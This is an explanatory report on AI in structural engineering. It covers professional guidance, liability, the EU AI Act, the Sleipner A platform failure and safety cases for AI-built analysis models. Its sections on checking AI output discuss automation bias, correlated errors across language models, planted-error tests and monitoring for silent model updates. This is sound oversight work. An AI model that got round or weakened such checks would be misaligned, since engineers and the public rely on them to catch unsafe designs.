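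*Policy Statement 573* (2024), from the American Society of Civil Engineers (ASCE), holds that civil engineers must keep responsibility for their projects and for public safety, and that AI can't replace the judgement of a licensed engineer. It sets out no procedure for engineers to follow. A later ASCE article on ethics (2025) warns that overreliance on AI may tempt engineers to exceed their technical competence. The US National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA) offers firms more practical help through its *Generative Artificial Intelligence Program*, which includes a sample AI policy and a short starting guide.

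Like IStructE, Engineering New Zealand compares AI to a junior colleague, but it allows AI to do more tasks. These include performing repetitive calculations, such as factored loads, and looking for load combinations the engineer has overlooked.

| Body | Calculations by a language model | Checking | Disclosure and records |
|---|---|---|---|
| IStructE | A person should do them | A competent human engineer, plus separate language models in categories 2 and 3 | Tell the client what the AI is for |
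| Engineers Europe | No ban; stricter controls for riskier uses | Formal verification and independent review for design decisions | Document AI that influences technical decisions |
| Engineering New Zealand | Repetitive ones allowed | The engineer verifies all key outputs | Get client consent for project data; record AI use in project files |
| ASCE | No specific rule | No procedure | No specific rule |

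All four leave responsibility with the engineer. The National Society of Professional Engineers, which represents licensed engineers in the US, also wants anyone who designs, develops, deploys or oversees AI with a direct impact on public safety to meet the same standards as a licensed engineer. That would include the programmers who train a crack detector, whereas the ASCE policy mentions only the civil engineer who uses the tool.

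### Who pays and who answers for an error

SGH's *Seven Questions on Artificial Intelligence and Its Use by AEC Design Professionals* (2024), by an engineer and a lawyer, explains the position in the United States. AI is not a legal person, so it can't take professional responsibility or certify a design. A licensed engineer of record must stamp each project's design, and that engineer's firm remains responsible for errors and omissions in the stamped documents. Software companies' licence terms disclaim all liability for the output and leave the user to verify it.

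If an AI tool undersizes a building's columns and the owner has to pay for strengthening, the owner would normally claim against the design firm. The firm might then try to recover the money from the software company, but the licence terms would prevent this unless a court refused to enforce them.

A firm's professional indemnity insurance may cover a claim over AI-assisted design, depending on the policy's limits and exclusions, so the firm should ask its insurer before using AI on a project. Even if the insurer pays, the engineer who signed the design can still face disciplinary action.

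*Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineer Practice* (2025), a case from NSPE's ethics board, examines what signing a document requires of an engineer. In this hypothetical case, an environmental engineer used AI for a report on a groundwater contaminant and for plans to modify groundwater infrastructure. The engineer checked the report thoroughly but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local regulations required.

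The board found it unethical that the engineer had sealed the plans without keeping "responsible charge" of the work, though it had no objection to the drafting tool itself. NSPE defines responsible charge as active involvement from conception to completion, and reviewing finished drawings doesn't qualify. An engineer should set guidelines and constraints for the AI, challenge its recommendations and understand the result.

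NSPE's definition is stricter than IStructE's review by a senior engineer. PE-Loop makes the main structural decisions before anyone looks at the design, so an engineer who only reviewed the finished tower design, however carefully, might not meet NSPE's definition. It is an open question whether writing the brief and choosing the code checks would be enough involvement.

Guidance also differs on whether to tell clients about AI use. IStructE wants firms to always be open about what they use AI for. The NSPE board found that engineers have no duty to disclose AI use unless the contract requires it, but recommends that they consider doing so when AI plays a significant role. SGH sees no need for explicit disclosure except for AI-generated or AI-altered images, audio and video.

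### Errors reported so far

The NSPE case is fictional, as are the eight cases in *Responsible AI in structural engineering* (Plevris and Hosamo, 2025), one of which concerns accountability when AI monitors a structure. No court judgment or disciplinary ruling about an AI error in structural work appears to be widely known, though a private settlement or local licensing decision could easily go unnoticed.

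Engineers in the UK can report safety concerns confidentially to CROSS (Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures), which has published more than 1,000 reports in about twenty years. It has publicised several errors involving ordinary software. Building Engineer's *Cross Report* describes an engineer who modelled a blockwork wall standing on a concrete slab as a concrete shell. The modelled wall presumably acted as a stiff beam and helped carry the load, which real blockwork can't do reliably. The resulting slab design was too weak.

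IStructE's *What we're learning from CROSS* describes what seems to be the same slab. It had less than half the reinforcement it needed, cracked after construction and required significant strengthening. Nobody had checked the modelling concept or the results, done basic hand calculations or independently reviewed the model. In another report, CROSS (2026) warns of a steel section with incorrect properties in structural analysis software.

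Language-model agents have made similar mistakes in tests, such as giving columns a beam's section. If such a mistake led to a defective building, the engineer might report it as a modelling error without mentioning AI. A lack of known AI cases is therefore weak evidence that AI has caused no errors on real projects. CROSS would learn more if reporters always stated whether they had used AI.

### Bridge monitoring and design tools under the EU AI Act

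The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements, such as risk management, record-keeping and human oversight, for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a regulated product, such as a rail system, or because its use is listed in Annex III.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* of 8 July 2026 amended the Act. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The rules for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to the updated timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Firms still have to promote adequate knowledge of AI, but they no longer have to ensure a specific level, according to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*.

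The part of Annex III closest to structural engineering is critical infrastructure. The law firm behind McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) lists three conditions, all of which a system must meet:

- Its intended use is as a safety component.
- Operators use it to manage and run road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the networks that supply electricity, heating, gas or water.
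- The organisation using it is a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive.

Design tools appear to fall outside this list, because designing a structure is not managing or operating it, and ordinary buildings aren't among the listed kinds of infrastructure. A strength predictor, a surrogate model or an agent that analyses a hospital's frame would therefore not normally be high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* does class software that sorts job applicants' CVs as high-risk.

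It is less clear whether AI for bridge monitoring counts as high-risk. In its draft examples, the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* classes AI that recognises heavy objects on vulnerable bridges as high-risk, because a failure could leave people on a bridge that is about to collapse. It excludes predictive maintenance, on the grounds that it is only one of several precautions and the infrastructure can operate safely without it.

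A damage alarm resembles both predictive maintenance and the heavy-object detector. One of the six safety functions that McCann FitzGerald lists from the draft guidelines is detecting maintenance needs that could directly compromise physical integrity if nobody acts on them, which describes a damage alarm well. The Commission's reasoning about predictive maintenance doesn't settle how to classify a damage alarm, because the Commission also calls the heavy-object detector an additional system that isn't needed for managing the bridge.

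A system that closes a road bridge automatically would probably be high-risk if the operator is a critical entity, while one that only helps to schedule inspections probably would not be. Alarms that lead an engineer to inspect the bridge fall between these cases. The alarm at Vänersborg is one example, though that bridge carries a railway, so it would not fit the road-traffic category in any case. An owner who cuts back inspections because the sensors have found nothing would weaken the argument that monitoring is just one precaution among several.

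The condition about critical entities means that the same system could be classified as high-risk on one operator's bridge but not on another's, even if the bridges were equally dangerous. The classification is therefore a poor guide to how carefully an engineer should test a monitoring system.

The European Commission's interpretation could also change. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The draft dates from May 2026, before the July amendment changed the definition of "safety component". The new definition covers components that fulfil a safety function and components whose failure endangers people or property (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*).

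Systems in use before 2 December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly. But those used by public authorities, which own many bridges, must comply by 2 August 2030, according to McCann FitzGerald. Developers also lack most of the technical standards that would help them show compliance. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI had appeared, on quality management.

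### The Building Safety Act and functional safety

The UK's Building Safety Act 2022, passed after the Grenfell Tower fire, and the building regulations that accompany it in England put duties on clients, designers and contractors, who must be competent for the work they take on. The Act has no separate rules for AI or other design software, so a designer who uses an AI tool has the same duty to produce a compliant design as one who doesn't.

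The rules are stricter for higher-risk buildings, mainly residential blocks at least 18 metres or seven storeys high. The Building Safety Regulator must approve the design before construction starts, and those responsible must keep a digital record of the building's safety information, known as the golden thread. It would be prudent for this record to include the name and version of any AI tool that influenced the structure. The lead designer and contractor must also have a system for reporting serious safety problems. Other concerns can be reported to CROSS, the official voluntary channel until 2028, according to ICE's *CROSS UK named as the official voluntary occurrence reporting system*.

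Functional safety is a separate field concerned with equipment that keeps people safe by acting correctly, such as a sensor and controller that stop a machine when someone reaches into it. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, discusses AI in such systems. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. ISO and IEC have drafted a successor, the ISO/IEC TS 22440 series, as a technical specification, which can set requirements.

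In structural engineering, these documents matter most where a system acts on its own, such as a monitor that lowers a barrier when a bridge moves too much. They are of little help with a random forest that predicts punching strength, because the model controls no equipment.

| Document | Deals with structures? | Deals with AI? | Legally binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IStructE's guidance pages | Yes | Yes | No |
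| Engineers Europe's advice note | As part of engineering generally | Yes | No |
| EN 1990 | Yes | No | Where national rules or contracts require it |
| Building Safety Act and regulations | Yes, for buildings | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act | Only some infrastructure in operation | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | No | Yes | No |

None of these documents sets binding rules specifically for AI in structural design, so the general duties of engineers and firms have to cover its use.

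### When the engineer can't check the output

Keeping the engineer responsible gives an injured person or a client someone to hold to account, even if the software maker has disclaimed liability. It also gives the engineer, who could lose their licence, a reason to test a tool before trusting it. The rule works best when checking a design is much quicker than producing it, as it is for a layout found with a surrogate model.

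The rule works less well when there is too much to check. Suppose an AI tool sizes 1,000 members and gets 10 wrong. An engineer checks 50 at random and would recognise any error among them. There is about a 60% chance that all 50 are correct, so the engineer would probably find nothing and sign. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one error, the engineer would have to check about 260 members. Checking all 1,000 at 15 minutes each would take 250 hours, which may be more time than the tool saved.

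SGH acknowledges that people get tired and can't realistically check gigabytes of output. It suggests that AI could check large volumes of work and point people to the areas that need attention. IStructE strongly discourages using language models to check designs without human review. The two positions are compatible if AI only directs the engineer's attention, but the engineer then needs another way to find errors in the members that the AI didn't flag.

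Other errors, such as a missed crack or a poor prediction for a member unlike any in the training data, cannot be seen in the output. The developer may be the only one who knows what the training data contained or whether the latest update changed the model. The engineer is responsible for the result but may have no right to this information unless the firm secures it in the contract.

Engineers' ability to check results may also decline. SGH asks how future engineers will learn to judge whether a result is sensible if they have never done the work themselves. IStructE's restriction on junior engineers' access addresses the same problem, but firms lose some of the savings that made AI attractive.

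Cortis and colleagues set the condition that engineers approve only what they understand and can justify. Following it would prevent many of these failures. An engineer who had no practical way to check a tool's output and no adequate evidence of its reliability would have to refuse to sign. Refusing is hard near a deadline, when the client has already paid for the faster service. NSPE's proposal would help by giving some of the duty to developers, who can test a model on unfamiliar structures before they sell it.

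## How to argue that one tool is safe enough for one use

An engineer who wants to sign off on a tool needs evidence that it is safe for that particular job, given how people will use and check it. A good record on other jobs is not enough. In 1991, a concrete platform failed even though experienced designers had used a well-known finite element program.

### The loss of Sleipner A

Sleipner A was a gas platform for the North Sea, with a concrete base 110 metres high made of 24 hollow cells. Between the cells were small triangular shafts called tricells, which filled with seawater. On 23 August 1991, a tricell wall failed while the builders were lowering the base into a Norwegian fjord to prepare for fitting the deck. *Resonating Cultures* (Wackers, 2004) reports that the base sank in 18 minutes and that all 22 people on board escaped.

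Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000), in *Failure of an Offshore Platform*, put the total loss at about $700 million. The design firm had hired Collins and Vecchio to study the failure. They express the wall's strength as a head, the depth of water that would produce the same pressure:

| Quantity | Head of water |
|---|---|
| Pressure the wall should have resisted safely | 70 m |
| Strength needed for a safety factor of 1.5 | 105 m |
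| Strength according to the design code | 120 m |
| Actual strength | about 65 m |
| Strength according to a later, more detailed analysis | 62 m |

The designers had underestimated the load effect and overestimated the resistance. Their finite element model gave too low a shear force at the ends of the wall, by 43% according to Wackers and 47% according to the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. The 1977 Norwegian concrete code overstated how much compression along the wall adds to its shear strength. As a result, the wall had no stirrups where it failed.

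The designers had divided the wall into too few elements, some of them skewed. The program, NASTRAN, was not at fault. Wackers found that a late change to the corners had cut the number of elements across the wall from six to four. The skew angles were 13 and 26 degrees, within the 45 degrees the team's handbook allowed. Reviewers had also approved similar elements in another part of an earlier platform.

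Several checks failed to prevent the loss. Collins and colleagues explain that software examined several thousand places under several hundred load cases and flagged the critical ones, which engineers could then check by hand. The software did not flag the ends of the tricell walls because the calculated shear was too low and the calculated strength too high. An outside verifier saw only the documents that the client selected. It raised concerns about irregular elements, but the design team judged those in the tricells harmless and kept them.

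A hand calculation would have exposed the faulty model. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), published by the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, points out that the shear follows from simple statics, because each end of the wall carries half the load. In its simplified model, the wall spans 5 metres. The pressure under 65 metres of seawater is about 650 kN per square metre, so each end carries 650 × 5 / 2, or about 1,600 kN per metre of height. The finite element analysis gave only about 900 kN, and that discrepancy should have stopped the work.

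Hand calculation may not have been sufficient for the design, although NAFEMS concludes that it would have been. The code formula put the wall's strength at 120 metres, above the required 105, so an engineer who entered the correct shear might still have approved the wall. Finding the error in the formula required a better theory or a physical test. *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (Draugen Industriminne, 2018) reports that the builder tested eight full-scale sections after the accident and that the results confirmed the engineers' explanation.

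Wackers disputes the usual view that the designers made a fundamental error. In his account, each choice was reasonable by the standards of the time and passed its reviews. If he is right, telling people to be more careful would not have helped much. Requiring a hand calculation for every type of wall, even those the software had not listed as critical, would have helped more. The same applies to AI tools that engineers use to decide where to look.

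### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Nuclear power, rail and aerospace have used safety cases for years. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe the usual parts in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*. A claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is a test result or other established fact, and an argument explains why the evidence supports the claim.

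It also helps to list doubts, meaning specific ways the argument could fail. For Sleipner A, the claim would have been that the tricell walls could resist 105 metres of water. The evidence was the computer output, and the argument was that a trusted program and an official code had produced it. Someone could have written down the doubt about whether there were enough elements near the ends of the wall, and settled it in an afternoon.

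Lee and colleagues argue that AI makes this method harder to apply. Engineers design conventional systems to a specification, but developers find out what a large AI model can do only after training it, and the supplier may later change the model. One response is to base the safety argument on a guard around the model rather than on the model itself. Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, cites Bloomfield and Rushby's proposal that engineers who can't establish that a component is reliable should surround it with a guard whose reliability they can establish. In checked use, the independent check serves as that guard.

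### A safety case for an office building

Suppose a firm wants a language-model agent to prepare the analysis model of a four-storey steel office building. The building measures 24 by 18 metres on plan and has 20 columns on a 6-metre grid. The firm claims that no more than 1 model in 100 will reach the design stage with an error that changes the force in any member by more than 10%.

Geng and colleagues' agents got about 1 in 10 models wrong in tests on three-dimensional frames. If the firm's agent has the same error rate, the checks have to find at least 9 in 10 of its faulty models.

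The firm first limits the range of structures. It permits steel frames of up to six storeys with rigid joints, a regular grid, columns that run straight down to the foundations, static loads and elastic analysis. It excludes bracing, beams that carry columns from above, earthquake design and existing buildings. The safety case then covers three main hazards:

| Hazard | Check | Result that stops the work |
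|---|---|---|
| Wrong load | Compare the total load with the support reactions | A difference of more than 1% |
| Wrong support | Calculate the sideways movement by hand | More than three times the hand result |
| Missing member | Compare with a separately built model | A member without a counterpart, or forces that differ by more than 10% |

To catch a wrong load, the engineer compares the sum of the reactions with the total load on the building. Each of the four levels carries 6.5 kN per square metre, so the total is 24 × 18 × 6.5 × 4 = 11,232 kN, excluding the weight of the frame. If the agent leaves the load off one 6-metre square of floor, the reactions fall by 234 kN, or 2.1%, which a 1% tolerance would catch but a 5% tolerance would miss. The engineer must take the floor load from the project documents, because a total calculated from the agent's own file would agree with the reactions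 even if the load was wrong. The check can't detect a heavy filing room placed in the wrong corner, because the total stays the same.

**Wrong support.** For a wind force H on the ground storey, n columns of height h and bending stiffness EI, and very stiff beams, the sideways movement is

movement = H × h³ / (12 × n × EI)

With H = 300 kN, h = 4 m, n = 20 and EI = 25,000 kN·m², this gives 3.2 mm for columns fixed at the base. For pinned bases, the 12 becomes 3 and the movement is 12.8 mm. Real beams bend, which increases both figures, and the limit of three times the hand result leaves some room for this. The engineer still has to decide from the base-plate drawings whether the bases are fixed. One pinned column among the 20 would hardly change the movement, so a short program should also list every column with no bending moment at its base.

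To find members the agent left out, a second engineer builds a model from the drawings without seeing the agent's, and a program compares the two. Modelling just one plane frame would be less work, but it would include at most 16 of the building's 124 beams. A complete second model takes about as long as building the first one by hand, so the agent saves time only if the firm would have built two models anyway. For a simple building, a program that compares the agent's members with the column grid may be enough to find missing members, but it would not find members with the wrong section.

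The firm also needs evidence that its engineers find errors with these checks. It can plant errors in some old models, mix them with sound ones and give them to engineers without saying which are which. If the engineers find all 29 planted errors of one kind, the firm can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1 in 10, because 0.9²⁹ is just under 0.05. That holds only if the planted errors resemble those the agent makes, which is the main doubt about this evidence. Engineers may also be more careful during a test than in everyday work.

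The safety case should state in advance what withdraws permission:

- The supplier changes the language model, or the firm changes its instructions or analysis software.
- Someone finds an error that had passed every check.
- The checks reveal a kind of error that isn't on the list of hazards.
- The agent's models fail the checks much more often than the assumed 1 in 10.
- Engineers start to miss planted errors in repeat tests.

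Until the firm has found the cause and repeated the relevant tests, its engineers build the models by hand. Permission to use the tool never covered projects outside the permitted range.

### Who checks, and how thoroughly

The 2002 edition of EN 1990 suggests three levels of checking, according to the consequences of failure:

| Consequences of failure | Example | Who checks the design |
|---|---|---|
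| Low | Barn | The person who prepared it |
| Medium | Office building | Someone else, under the firm's own procedures |
| High | Packed grandstand | A different organisation |

Annex B of the new edition covers design checking. Formichi describes it as guidance whose use depends on each country's legal system. Dundar (2026) gives British engineers similar advice in *Checking regime for permanent building works* and emphasizes keeping checks in proportion to risk.

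The depth of a check matters too. IStructE's *Calculation model design and check certificate* distinguishes a review of the process, spot checks on critical areas, a basic check for failures that could cause collapse or significant damage, and a full check of every element. Spot checks work only if the checker chooses the right spots, and at Sleipner A engineers relied on software to choose them.

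At the lowest level of checking, engineers check their own models and know why they made each choice. When an agent builds the model, the engineer checking it may never have considered the alternatives. An agent's review of its own output isn't an independent check at any level. For the office building, the engineer who ran the agent should therefore check the model first, and then a colleague who wasn't involved should check it.

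### Two checks with the same blind spot

If two checks each miss 1 error in 10, together they miss 1 in 100 only if their misses are independent. Suppose there are 1,000 errors and each check misses 100. Both checks use the same out-of-date drawing, so they both miss the same 50 errors. Each also misses 50 of the other 950 at random, so both miss about 3 of those (50 × 50/950). Together they miss about 53 errors, compared with 10 if their misses were independent.

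| | Errors missed by both checks, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Independent misses | 10 |
| Half of each checker's misses come from the same drawing | 53 |

A third checker using the same drawing would still miss the 50 errors. Comparing the drawing with the latest revision could remove them all and would take much less time than another full check.

Language models from different companies can make the same mistakes. Tan cites a 2025 study of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that the models' errors were substantially correlated. The errors of larger, more accurate models were highly correlated even across providers. A second language model may still find some mistakes, but a firm shouldn't multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both models will be wrong. This is another reason IStructE's rule on separate language models may not be enough.

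### How well engineers catch errors

Little direct evidence exists on how many errors design checks catch. In *Design of a Human Reliability Assessment model for structural engineering*, de Haan, Terwel and Al-Jibouri (2014) simulated the design of a concrete frame, using assumed error rates for each task. Without checks, 78% of designs were free of errors. Self-checking raised this to 85%, and a superior's check raised it to 89%.

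The superior's check did more for safety than the last four points suggest. It almost eliminated designs with far too little reinforcement and cut the simulated probability of failure for an experienced designer's frame from 1.1 to 0.3 in 1,000. But this result partly follows from how the simulation works. The simulated checker reconsiders any value that looks unrealistic, so large errors are the easiest to find, while a wrong value that looks normal would pass. De Haan and colleagues say their figures are useful only for comparing design processes.

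The engineering firm Arup, in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, also considers formal checks very unlikely to catch every mistake in a building design. Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs* describes faulty designs for house extensions, mostly by people who had used design software incorrectly. The engineer who reported them says some local authorities don't employ anyone to check such calculations.

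Research on automation in other fields gives more reason for concern. Tan cites a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which found that experts as well as novices rely too much on automated systems. People overlook problems the system doesn't flag and accept its wrong advice, and training alone doesn't prevent this. In a study by Bansal and colleagues, people were more likely to accept an AI system's recommendations, right or wrong, when the system explained them. Asking the agent to explain its frame model may therefore make a checker more confident without improving the check.

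None of these studies measured how often structural engineers find errors in a model built by AI. A firm can reduce the risk of missed errors by having the engineer write down the expected total load, sideways movement and largest bending moment before opening the agent's results. An engineer who sees the results first may unconsciously adjust a rough estimate to match.

### When the supplier changes the model

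Lee and colleagues note that suppliers can update a language model without the owner's control, so a firm can't assume that it is still using the agent it tested. The model's name may stay the same after an update, which is one reason Yang and Wang couldn't explain the sudden drop in Claude Opus 5's rejections.

The firm can ask in its contract for a fixed version of the language model, or run an open model on its own computers. Its records for tracking earlier projects should include the model's version, the instructions and the analysis software.

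The firm should also keep a set of reference frames with known answers and regularly test the agent on them. Suppose the agent normally gets 2% of such frames wrong, and the firm suspends it if it fails on three or more of 50 different frames. If an update raises the error rate to 10%, the test has an 89% chance of detecting the change. If the rate is still 2%, the chance of a false alarm is 8%. At the speed and price per run that Geng and colleagues reported, 50 runs would take about two and a half hours and cost less than $10.

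The reference frames must stay private, or a later language model might learn the answers in training. Passing the test also doesn't show that the checkers will catch the remaining errors, because an update can make errors fewer but harder to spot. For example, the new version might produce a plausible but wrong load instead of a file that won't open. The firm should then repeat the planted-error test with mistakes made by the new version.

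### Assigning AI task by task

A single judgment about the agent may be too crude, because preparing a frame model involves several different tasks. In October 2026, Tan, of Queen's University Belfast, proposed giving each task its own rule for whether AI takes part and how its output is accepted. The table applies this scheme to the office building.

| Type | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A | AI output enters only if it passes a fixed, repeatable check | Joints and members, compared with the approved grid |
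| B | AI output enters if its score passes a threshold set from many earlier cases | None; the firm has too few similar buildings |
| C, adjudicate | AI writes a draft, and a named person accepts or rejects it | Loads taken from the drawings |
| C, assist | AI advises, but a named person makes the decision | Fixed or pinned column bases |
| D | Established software does the work without AI | Solving the equations |
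| E | People do the work without AI | Signing the design |

The letters stand for different kinds of assurance, not grades. If the checking program is sound, type A guarantees that every accepted model obeys the written rule, whichever version of the agent produced it. It doesn't guarantee that the rule is right, so a wrong model can pass if the approved grid is out of date. Type C guarantees only that an authorised person made the decision, and that person can be mistaken.

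Type B gives a statistical guarantee that holds for one version of the AI and one population of cases. In Tan's simplest case, a 1% limit on wrong outputs requires 299 accepted cases without an error, by the same arithmetic as for any error-free test record. A manufacturer of near-identical warehouses might collect that many, but a firm whose buildings are all different could not.

Each task also has a fallback and a status of "ready" or "not ready". AI may take part only if evidence supports every condition the rule depends on. A firm could therefore classify the agent's geometry as type A but still have to build the geometry by hand until someone has tested the checking program.

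Tan tried the scheme on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 tasks. An AI-written program for the wing's geometry passed all 23 fixed checks at the first attempt. The calculated stresses looked acceptable, but the planned test had not given enough evidence of whether a finer mesh would change them. Under the scheme's rules, the stresses therefore could not pass and were referred to an engineer. A similar rule could have stopped the work on Sleipner A. But this was a single trial, run by Tan, who created the scheme and does not claim that the trial shows the wing is safe or that the method saves time.

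According to Tan, a 2024 paper by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency classifies AI by how authority is divided between people and the system. Level 1 AI assists a human, while level 2 AI works with humans as a team. Sublevels depend on what the AI does and how much authority the user keeps. An agent that suggests possible column supports would resemble level 1. An agent that builds the structural model is harder to classify, because the engineer formally keeps full authority but may not examine every choice.

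Aviation's rules for software tools may be a closer comparison. Tan explains that a tool used to develop aircraft software may need formal qualification, at a level that depends on the harm the tool could do and on how critical the software is. On that principle, the same agent would need stronger evidence for a grandstand than for a barn, and stronger evidence still if nobody checked its models. Aircraft makers can spread the cost of such evidence over many identical aircraft, but a structural engineering firm would have to spread it over buildings that differ, which is a good reason to keep the permitted range narrow.
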